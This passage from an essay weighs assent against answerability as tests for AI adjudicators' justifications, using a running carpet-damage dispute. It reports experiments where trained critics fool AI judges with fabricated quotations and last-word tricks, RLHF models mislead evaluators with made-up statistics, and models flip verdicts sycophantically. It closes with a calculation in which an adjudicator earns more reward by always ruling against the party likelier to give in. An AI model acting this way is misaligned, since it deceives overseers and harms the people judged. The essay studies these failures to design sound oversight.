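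In early trials without a word limit, however, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the limits, Bob learned to quibble over the wording of problems as well as to point out steps that Alice had really skipped. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them.

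When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began to make up quotations and accuse Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of whichever verdict was correct. Bob learned to do this very slowly, although another experiment showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Knowing the truth and persuading someone of it seem to be quite different skills, which is a problem for scoring reasons by whether they persuade.

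In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the main judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, after its opponent could no longer reply.

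Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and also give the critic the last word. They show one training run for each set-up, although other runs behaved similarly. Bob had the same incentive, and in the main version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment he also spoke last, so these rules can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems. A critic who has to object to mostly correct solutions has few honest objections to make. A critic of an adjudicator that is usually right would often be in the same position.

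The quality of the critic matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy for five pairs of models working on programming and logic puzzles, letting the critic choose whether to agree with a solution. Debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Their judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. A consultant's defence of its own solution made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

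In the carpet case, a critic would therefore be most useful for pointing out details the judge doesn't see, such as bald patches in the tenant's photographs.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further replies added nothing. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* that extra rounds did help when answers were selected for their success with the judge. The two results are compatible, since a judge may need only one good objection to an ordinary answer but needs more help against a system that has learned the judge's weaknesses.

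### How far advocates sway AI judges in legal cases

Many legal disputes, unlike mathematics problems, have no obvious right answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the court judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win.

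Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each should therefore have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this:

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of cases)

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. Every AI judge was persuadable to some extent. The better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time.

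Some of this is desirable, since a judge who can't be persuaded isn't giving anyone a hearing. But if a landlord's AI advocate wins 70% of evenly balanced disputes against a tenant's cheaper one, the tenant can fairly object that the landlord's budget decided the case. A justification written afterwards wouldn't reveal this, because it would present the winning argument as simply the better one.

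A low score wasn't always a good sign either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the hardest models to persuade when it heard both sides. But it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the parties in a set of these cases, and 82% of the time when it heard only the side it had first ruled against. It probably couldn't tell which of two arguments was stronger, so its choices were close to random. Even the best models in the swapping test changed their verdicts in 11% of cases.

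In the experiments with one side, the verdict also depended on who seemed to be arguing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, reversed its first verdict in 11% of cases when it was given the facts afresh with an argument for the other side. When the same argument came from a user replying to its earlier verdict, it reversed in 55% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which has less effect when two opposing parties address the judge, because the judge can't agree with both. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict less often when its earlier answer was visible.

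It is less clear what made some arguments better than others. Advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments in the real case beat copies of themselves that hadn't in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so legal substance seems to matter a little. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been responding to something that people with legal training don't value.

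### Advisers who look for the point that divides them

An alternative is to stop rewarding the two sides for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of strong models expert-level questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In each turn, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux (the premise or step that divided them), and decided whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when the models agreed or after five turns. A weaker AI judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

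In the carpet case, one adviser might say the tenant owes $600 and the other $450. They agree about the price, the age and the formula, so the crux is whether the carpet should have lasted nine years or six. The judge, or the tenant, could then look for evidence about that figure without having to weigh two complete arguments.

On average, the judges answered 62.1% of the questions correctly after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after a debate. They answered 57.0% correctly when each adviser argued without seeing the other's case, and 19.6% with no help. The method did best with the weakest judges, but with stronger judges it did slightly worse than debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and didn't train any models this way.

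The comparison with debate makes the method look better than it is. A judge who always followed the stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though the judge might not know which adviser was stronger. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases it judged. Almost all the mistakes must therefore have come from advisers agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, roughly four in ten discussions ended this way.

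### What a concession shows

Agreement of this kind requires at least one adviser to concede. Debate research usually treats concessions as a problem. In Irving and colleagues' original game, a debater who switches answers loses. Carro and colleagues required debaters to keep a consistent position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge, and Elasky and colleagues did not let debaters change sides after the opening. These rules keep both arguments in front of the judge, but they discard concessions, which look like useful evidence because they come from an opponent with every reason to object.

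How useful it is depends on the same kind of ratio as the tenant's assent, in this case between how often debaters concede when they are wrong and how often they do when they are right. Jiang and colleagues report how often each adviser kept or changed a right or a wrong answer, which is enough to work this out for every turn in which the two disagreed:

| Adviser | Conceded when wrong | Conceded when right |
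|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether or not it had been right, so its concessions are practically no evidence that it was wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking conceded more often when it was wrong than when it was right. If it had a 50% chance of being wrong beforehand, its concession would raise that to about 64%.

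Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the other side's argument. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions and looked at the questions on which they disagreed. When asked only to reconsider, without seeing any other answers, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another copy's answer in a separate condition, where each copy could see what the others had chosen but not why. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

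The copies were somewhat selective. After adjusting for how many others supported the original answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong copies switched to an available right answer 33% of the time, while right copies switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. In the third condition, the copies could also read one another's full reasoning. Individual accuracy rose a little further, but the majority answer was no more accurate than after simple reconsideration, at 77.35% in both cases.

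A debater with a reward at stake might concede more selectively than these cooperative models. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because each concession reduced its reward. Its later concessions might be more informative, but the researchers don't report how often they were justified. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic agreed early as part of its attack.

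If a debater honestly looks for an objection and finds none, that doesn't prove much either. Irving and colleagues originally hoped that a judge could rely on an argument the other side could not refute. Later human debates about physics raised the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that neither side can locate the mistake. Michael and colleagues left the question of how serious this problem is in practice to future work on harder questions.

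Suppose the tenant's AI representative first argues that the carpet should have lasted six years, then accepts nine. To test whether this concession is good evidence, the operator could use Hao and colleagues' method and run the representative again in separate sessions, once with a bare request to reconsider, once with the landlord's unsupported statement that nine years is right, and once with the manufacturer's specification. If the representative concedes equally often in all three, its concession is not evidence of how long the carpet should have lasted. If it concedes mainly when it sees the specification, the concession is better evidence, although the operator can then read the specification too.

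## Answering the losing party's objections instead of winning assent

It is hard to tell why a tenant, or the tenant's AI representative, has conceded. An operator can avoid the problem by ignoring agreement and scoring the justification on how well it answers the tenant's best objections. The score doesn't change if the tenant still thinks $600 is outrageous. This approach is answerability, the main alternative to assent as a reading of the losing-party criterion. Its theory comes mostly from philosophers who wanted a better way than formal logic to judge everyday arguments.

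### Truth, acceptance and the audience

In formal logic, a good argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin thought this standard was of limited use to people in a dispute. Johnson (2010), in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, describes how Hamblin compared standards based on truth, knowledge and acceptance in his book *Fallacies*. Hamblin favoured acceptance because people usually argue from beliefs they can't be certain of, and can convince someone only by starting from premises that person accepts.

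By Hamblin's standard, the depreciation sum is a good argument if the tenant accepts the $900 price, the carpet's age, the nine-year life and the rule that combines them. The tenant can accept all of that and still inconsistently deny owing $600, so the standard doesn't quite require assent. But the standard has a serious weakness, because it also counts an argument as good when the tenant accepts a forged invoice.

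In a passage that *Four critical essays on argumentation* quotes, Hamblin answered that truth and validity "are onlookers' concepts", and that anyone who steps outside a dispute to adjudicate has only their own standards to go on. The carpet has a definite age whatever anyone believes, but whoever scores the adjudicator's letter must still rely on their own view of that age.

The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca also thought that an argument depends on its audience, but they distinguished persuasive arguments from convincing ones. According to *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002), they called an argument persuasive if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is presented as one that every rational being should accept. The agreement of this universal audience is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", so an operator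 can't measure it by surveying tenants. The false line about other adjudicators might persuade this tenant but shouldn't convince the universal audience.

The difficulty is that the speaker has to imagine the universal audience. Among those who could embody it, the publisher's summary of Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's *The New Rhetoric* lists God, all reasonable and competent people, and an elite. An adjudicator that imagines "any reasonable tenant" could easily imagine one who already agrees with it.

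### The duty to answer

Ralph Johnson, the Canadian philosopher who wrote the paper on Hamblin, argued that premises and a conclusion make up only part of a complete argument. The rest, which he called the dialectical tier, consists of replies to well-known objections and to rival positions. The auditor's version of the carpet letter has no such replies, while the tenant's version starts with them.

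Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, accepted most of this but saw that the process might never end, because every reply can attract a new objection. She therefore distinguished an exhaustive case, which answers every objection raised so far, from a good case, which answers only the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would ruin the argument if it were right, or if the audience takes it seriously, even if the speaker finds it silly. This is more generous to the tenant than the contractualist limits on objections. If the tenant insists that they have rented for twenty years without a complaint, the adjudicator should briefly explain why that doesn't change what the carpet was worth.

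Other philosophers have objected that even a limited duty to reply is too demanding. The philosopher Scott Aikin defends the duty by arguing that an objection can defeat a hearer's reason for believing a conclusion, and that a good reply can defeat the objection. On this view, a tenant who knows of a strong, unanswered objection to the nine years isn't yet justified in accepting the $600, even if the arithmetic is sound.

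The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote rules for an ideal critical discussion, in which two sides try to settle a disagreement on its merits. Neither side may stop the other from raising doubts, and anyone who makes a claim has to defend it when asked. A side that fails to defend its claim must withdraw it, and a side whose doubts have been answered must drop them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes, they treated fallacies as violations of such rules.

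An adjudicator that issues a final order and accepts no reply breaks these rules, however good its letter is. A tenant who repeats a complaint that the adjudicator has already answered breaks them too. Nobody can make the tenant drop a doubt, which is a good reason to score the adjudicator's answer and not the tenant's beliefs.

### Critical questions for the carpet

These theories don't specify which objections an operator should expect. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues provided a partial list by cataloguing common patterns of everyday argument, which they called argumentation schemes. Examples include arguments from expert opinion, analogy and consequences. Each scheme comes with critical questions about how an argument of that kind can fail. The conclusion stands provisionally, but falls if the arguer can't answer a question that applies.

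The adjudicator's letter uses the argument from an established rule:

1. Tenants who ruin an item must pay for the use that was left in it.
2. This tenant ruined a $900 carpet with six of its nine years left.
3. So, unless the case is an exception, the tenant must pay $600.

| Critical question | An objection the tenant could raise |
|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this case? | The carpet was already in shreds when I moved in. |
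| Does another rule conflict with it or override it? | My lease caps what I owe for damage at $400. |
| Is this case an exception? | The carpet rotted because the landlord wouldn't repair a leaking window. |

None of these questions directly tests the nine-year figure. If it came from the carpet's manufacturer, the adjudicator is also relying on an argument from expert opinion. The critical questions for that kind of argument include whether the expert is trustworthy and whether other experts agree. A manufacturer has a motive to exaggerate how long its carpets last, so the adjudicator should look for a second source.

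The method is only as good as its list of objections. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, points out that Walton abstracts his schemes from groups of similar arguments. The list may therefore miss objections that people have rarely raised.

Someone has to judge the adjudicator's reply. Govier's tests for a good argument, based on earlier work by Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, are that the premises are acceptable, that they are relevant to the conclusion, and that together they give adequate grounds for it. "The landlord wrote very politely" may be an acceptable premise, but it's irrelevant to what the carpet was worth. The letter that charges the full $900 without mentioning the carpet's age has acceptable and relevant premises, but they don't give adequate grounds for the charge. This makes adequate grounds the most useful test against an adjudicator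 that misleads people by omission.

### How well people and models judge arguments

Researchers who want computers to assess arguments have tried to measure these qualities separately. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, grouped them under three headings. Cogency is close to Govier's tests. Effectiveness means the argument persuades its audience. Reasonableness means it helps resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting expected counterarguments. Assent corresponds to effectiveness, and answerability mostly to reasonableness, though an answer also has to be cogent.

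Three experts rated 304 short arguments from online debates. Their ratings of effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81 with their ratings of cogency and 0.75 with their ratings of reasonableness. These correlations may not show that persuasive arguments are usually good ones, or that an operator could measure whichever quality is easiest in place of the others. The experts judged how persuasive the arguments were, but nobody checked whether the arguments had changed a reader's mind. The same experts also supplied all the ratings, so an argument they liked probably scored well on everything.

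The experts rated 231 of the 304 arguments as poor at rebutting counterarguments, and only one as good. People who argue online rarely answer the other side, so a model trained on such arguments would have few good examples of rebuttal.

The experts often disagreed, too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even the two who agreed most reached only 0.44 for cogency, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.50 for reasonableness. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) had trained linguists and paid online workers rate 5,285 arguments. The two groups' agreement was between 0.42 and 0.53 on posts from question-and-answer forums, but no higher than 0.21 on posts from debate forums. Irony caused some of the disagreement. One post defended censorship because otherwise "Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged", and one linguist gave it the lowest possible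 score for effectiveness while another gave it the highest.

AI models agree with people only moderately. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare pairs of arguments on the same topic and choose the better one. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γ<sub>i</sub>:

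probability that argument 1 beats argument 2 = γ<sub>1</sub> ÷ (γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>)

If the honest letter has a strength of 3 and the soothing letter a strength of 1, for example, the honest letter should win three comparisons out of four. The best model's agreement with people's choices was 0.49, again on a scale where 0 is chance. Its rankings correlated with the human ones at between 0.33 and 0.48. Only one person had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from careless or unusual human judgements. The models rarely contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated the test, but this consistency doesn't show that their choices were right.

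### Can models defend their verdicts?

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, combined Walton's questions with Govier's tests. This is the most direct study of answerability so far. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas from a collection designed to have no clearly right answer, and put each model through four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers keep both its reasoning trace and its justification.
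2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argumentation scheme in each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions. It defends its trace and its justification separately.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 act as judges. They score each answer on Govier's three tests, then score the defence as a whole.

GPT-5.4's developer encrypts the model's traces, so the researchers could score only its justifications. After a few other losses, they had 6,778 scores, two for each of 3,389 defences. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one test, and people settled the disagreements. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because only about 18% of the scores recorded a failure. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time.

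The average scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that a defence partly met the tests:

| Model | Average score | Failed at least one test | Different scheme in trace and justification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 37.5% |
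| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 42.0% |

Every model did fairly well on average. Their answers were almost always relevant and usually acceptable, and when they failed, it was mostly by giving inadequate grounds or not fully addressing the questions. Claude failed more than ten times as often as DeepSeek but had the same average score, because its very acceptable and relevant answers made up for its weakness elsewhere. An average could similarly hide an adjudicator's failure to answer the tenant's main objection.

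Claude also served as a judge and wrote the critical questions, but this probably doesn't explain its failures, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude on the questioning as a whole about as often as Claude failed itself. Llama's results are less reliable because it often didn't follow the required format, and the software then wrongly treated its whole reply as reasoning.

The models defended their traces slightly better than their justifications, by 0.035 points for acceptability and 0.027 for adequate grounds, with practically no difference in the relevance of individual answers. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models leave trade-offs and possible failures out of the text they write for readers. But only the models defending their traces could see both texts, while the others saw just the justification, so the small advantage may come from having more material to draw on.

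The change of scheme is more worrying. Each model with readable traces reasoned one way and justified its verdict another way on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Both traces and justifications usually weighed an action against the values it would serve, but justifications appealed to consequences in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for traces. An adjudicator might similarly choose $600 because it seems fair to both sides, then write that a lower award would encourage tenants to be careless. The tenant could refute the point about carelessness without addressing the reason for the verdict.

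Unlike faithfulness tests, this comparison doesn't show what caused a verdict. In addition, a single model classified all the schemes, and many arguments fit more than one scheme, so some of the changes may be inconsistent labelling. An operator could still use a change of scheme as a reason to have someone read both texts.

### When an honest concession lowers the score

Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more hedging. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" appeared about 13 times per 1,000 words in defences with poor grounds and 9 times in the others. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1% of the scores. More often, they kept the verdict and weakened the claim supporting it.

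Suppose the tenant asks why the carpet should last nine years, and the adjudicator replies that lifetimes vary and other figures might also be reasonable, but still orders $600. A judge might reasonably mark this reply down, because it makes the adjudicator's claim harder to attack without conceding anything to the tenant. Walton and his colleague Erik Krabbe warned that a dialogue becomes pointless if an arguer evades commitment whenever things get difficult, or never retracts anything.

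But suppose the tenant proves that the carpet was a cheap grade that lasts eight years. The adjudicator should then admit its mistake and reduce the order to $562.50. The scoring in this study can't distinguish this correction from evasion, because it records only that the model has narrowed its claim. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this problem, and think a concession is a failure only when the justification addresses nobody in particular, as in their test. When someone is there to accept or reject the justification, a concession can be a step towards agreement. They tried to tell good concessions from bad ones by searching for phrases such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

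On Govier's account, an arguer can answer an objection by rebutting it or by amending the argument or conclusion, as long as good reasons support the reply. By that standard, "lifetimes vary" is neither a rebuttal nor an amendment. Reducing the order to $562.50 is an amendment, and a judge can check whether the evidence supports it. Reducing the order because the tenant is upset would change the conclusion without a good reason, so it should score badly too. The judge should therefore score the adjudicator's final position and its reasons for the change, instead of deducting points for every departure from the first letter.

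### Who chooses the objections?

An operator who wants high scores could choose objections that are easy to answer. Even one who wants to be fair may not think of the difficult ones. Govier describes interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people about the causes of problems such as unemployment. Half couldn't state an objection to their own view. One person said their opponents would have "every possible argument", but the person couldn't name any.

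Walton's critical questions help here because they don't depend on the adjudicator's imagination. But they are generic, and in the Henselmans experiment the model that adapted them to each dilemma wasn't allowed to add any facts. It could have produced a question about whether the carpet was an exceptional case, but it would have had no information about the leaking window. Henselmans and colleagues also cite recent work by Flechtner, who found that simulations with language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. A simulated tenant can probably test the adjudicator's logic fairly well, but it can't supply facts that only the real tenant observed.

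The obvious remedy is for the adjudicator to send the tenant the critical questions before it makes a final order. It could ask whether anything other than the tenant's use had damaged the carpet, and whether the lease has a rule about damage. This would help tenants who have a good objection but don't know that it matters. The operator could then score the adjudicator on its answers to both the tenant's own objections and the standard ones. Including the standard ones would keep the test reasonable when a tenant writes badly or doesn't reply.

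### A good defence of a wrong verdict

A more serious objection is that answerability doesn't guarantee correctness. Govier says that an argument can pass her tests and have a false conclusion, because acceptable premises can turn out to be false and adequate grounds can fall short of proof. Opponents may have an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion.

Lumer (2026) defends the view that the standard aim of an argument is to lead someone to a justified belief. On that view, leaving the tenant unable to reply isn't enough if they still have no good reason to believe that they owe $600.

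As with assent, a successful defence is good evidence only if defences of wrong orders pass much less often than defences of right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of orders are right, and that judges pass 90% of the defences of right orders and 80% of the defences of wrong ones. A successful defence then raises the chance that an order is right from 80% to only about 82%. If better questions led judges to pass only 30% of the defences of wrong orders, a successful defence would raise the chance to about 92%.

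Henselmans and colleagues couldn't measure this, because their dilemmas have no agreed answers. An operator could measure it by taking old disputes with well-established facts and having the adjudicator defend the right sum in some and a wrong sum in others. Even if wrong sums pass as often as right ones, the test may still catch an adjudicator that contradicts itself or relies on a premise someone can show is false.

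### Why the adjudicator shouldn't referee

Answering an objection is also different from having the power to decide whether it succeeds. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes contestation, the process of challenging an AI decision, as an argument. In its idealised version, someone learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, and considers whether to challenge it. If they do, they present their case, the system may defend its decision, and somebody resolves the dispute.

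Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank whose AI system refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The applicant can dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the bank has the wrong income figure. They can also dispute the norm, by arguing that fair-lending principles should override the bank's debt limit. He thinks AI systems can't and shouldn't judge such disputes about their own decisions.

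The carpet case shows why this is sensible. An adjudicator that took the nine years from an unreliable table will probably consult the same table when the tenant complains. If it can see its first letter, it may defend the letter to stay consistent, or concede to please the tenant. A separate model would reduce these problems, but it might share the first one's mistakes, and the operator would still choose the model and its instructions. A legislature or a court, not either model, should decide whether tenants should pay for lost use at all.

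Real disputes are messier than the idealised version. Diakopoulos cites a study by Pi and colleagues of dozens of challenges to AI systems, in which operators sometimes denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed. An adjudicator could score very well for its answers even if the operator ignored every challenge. Diakopoulos also notes that groups can often gather more information and keep up pressure for longer than one person. A single tenant can't easily find out how long carpets last, but a tenants' union could commission a test and dispute the nine-year figure on behalf of everyone who had paid because of it.

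Human review doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Diakopoulos cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who argue that human operators need access to the reasons that bear on a decision and the authority to act on them. A reviewer who sees only the adjudicator's polished letter can't tell where the nine years came from. Even with access to the reasons, a reviewer who isn't allowed to change the $600 can only explain the decision to the tenant again.

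## Using the criterion as a test and as a training reward

A reviewer who can change the $600 can correct only one order at a time. An operator with thousands of cases also needs to know how good the adjudicator's letters are overall, and a developer may want to train the adjudicator to write better ones. The losing party's reaction is useful for testing the letters, but using it as a training reward can make wrong verdicts more convincing.

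### Testing with right and wrong verdicts

An operator could simply show the letters to losing parties and count how many accept the verdict. But a high count may only mean that the adjudicator can persuade people of anything. A better test compares how persuasive it is when it is right and when it is wrong:

1. Collect old disputes whose facts are no longer in doubt.
2. Have the adjudicator write the best letter it can for the right verdict in each dispute, and another for a wrong one.
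3. Show the letters to people in the losing party's position, so that nobody sees both letters from the same dispute.
4. Ask each person whether the verdict is right.
5. Subtract the assent rate for wrong verdicts from the rate for right ones.

If people accept 40% of the right verdicts and 10% of the wrong ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. About 30 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the operator would need about 350 in each. The operator should also report the ratio of the two rates, because when hardly anyone finds the letters convincing, the gap can be small even if the ratio is high.

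The test is fair only if the adjudicator tries equally hard in both cases. Models sometimes abandon a false position they have been told to defend, and half-hearted letters for the wrong verdicts would make the gap look larger than it is. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, dealt with this by training one model to play two roles. In its helpful role, the model earned a reward for solving grade-school maths problems correctly and convincing a smaller model, the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while the only mistake in a later one was in turning words into an equation.

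An operator could train a sneaky adjudicator in the same way, but would then own a system trained to defend wrong orders. An easier method is to plant a mistake in the case file, for example by changing the carpet's expected life from six years to nine, and let the adjudicator write in good faith. The resulting errors are also closer to the ones it will make in use.

The operator should then swap the parties, using mirror-image disputes in which the facts favour the tenant. For instance, if the carpet was nine years old, the landlord should get nothing. If landlords accept 20% of right verdicts against them and 10% of wrong ones, the letters help tenants tell right verdicts from wrong ones much better than they help landlords. An overall average would hide this difference.

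Even a large gap doesn't help the operator detect a letter that defends the right verdict dishonestly. In the invented example of the false line about other adjudicators, both letters ordered the correct $600, but the honest one persuaded 40 tenants in 100 and the dishonest one 60. To catch this, the operator can go back to the same people a few weeks later, show them the full file and a list of any false or misleading claims in the letter, and ask again. If the dishonest letter's figure falls to 40 and the honest letter's stays at 40, the false line probably accounted for the difference. The delay also lets the operator measure how much of the agreement lasts.

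### Who can stand in for the losing party

Real tenants know the carpet's condition and have money at stake. An operator can't send them wrong orders to test whether they accept them, but it can use the mistakes the adjudicator already makes. If a fifth of the orders are wrong, a thorough audit of 150 randomly chosen cases should find about 30 wrong ones, enough to detect a large gap between how tenants judge right and wrong orders. The operator would have to ask the tenants for their opinion of the orders before the audit and correct the wrong ones afterwards.

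Role-players can safely receive wrong orders, but they have no memories of the flat, so the operator would have to give them private facts, such as a photograph of bald patches that the adjudicator hasn't seen. They also need something to lose, so the operator could give each of them some money, take part of it away under the order, and let them pay a small fee to appeal. This would be better than paying them for accuracy, which would turn them into neutral judges.

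Simulated losing parties are the cheapest option, and some evidence suggests that simulations can predict people's reactions. *Supernotes* (2024) describes a system that drafts short corrections to social media posts and chooses between them using a simulated jury of raters. In 70% of tests on existing notes for new posts, the jury picked the note that real raters had found most helpful. People preferred the system's own notes to the best existing ones in 75.2% of comparisons. But those raters weren't losing parties, and in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, most models told to hold a false belief were harder to correct than people who actually held it.

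A substitute for human judges can also be accurate enough for a test but unsafe as a training reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the two simplest automatic tests for each computer program as a cheap substitute for people checking it. The results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgments. Yet a model trained to pass these tests learned to write wrong programs that also passed the tests people wrote. People accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training.

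### What training on assent does

Suppose a developer rewards the adjudicator whenever the tenant accepts the verdict. Starting from the earlier invented figures, training raises the assent rate from 40% to 80% for right orders and from 10% to 70% for wrong ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right orders that tenants accept | 320 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Wrong orders that tenants accept | 20 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
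| Average assent | 34% | 78% |
| Chance that an accepted order is right | 94% | 82% |

The developer sees average assent more than double, although the adjudicator is right exactly as often as before. Tenants now accept seven times as many wrong orders. A refusal is as informative as it was before training, since about 73% of refused orders are still right. But tenants now refuse only 60 wrong orders instead of 180, so fewer errors are flagged.

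Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. The reward came from a second model trained to predict people's preferences from a widely used collection of ratings. Evaluators then had three minutes to choose between two answers, and earned twice as much if they chose correctly. After training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. When the reward was instead based on ratings of this particular task, they chose wrongly 58.5% of the time.

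The model had learned to make up more convincing statistics, pick out passages that seemed to support its answer, and defend the same answer throughout, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

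Those evaluators had no stake in either answer, so a tenant might be harder to fool. The models were also small, but the larger model Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to fool its AI judge too.

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their maths model only for convincing the verifier. In each round they trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on examples from that round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually withstood a full training run. The researchers found no clear sign that this training made the solutions easier for people to judge. A developer could similarly retrain a simulated tenant each time the adjudicator learned to fool it, but would need to know the right verdicts to do so.

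### Ruling against the party who gives in

If the adjudicator also chooses the verdict, it can earn more by choosing who loses. Suppose half of all disputes should go against the tenant and half against the landlord. After training, tenants accept 80% of right orders against them and 70% of wrong ones. Landlords have more experience of disputes and accept only 50% and 40%. The average reward is then:

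deciding every case correctly = (0.80 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.65

always ruling against the tenant = (0.80 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.75

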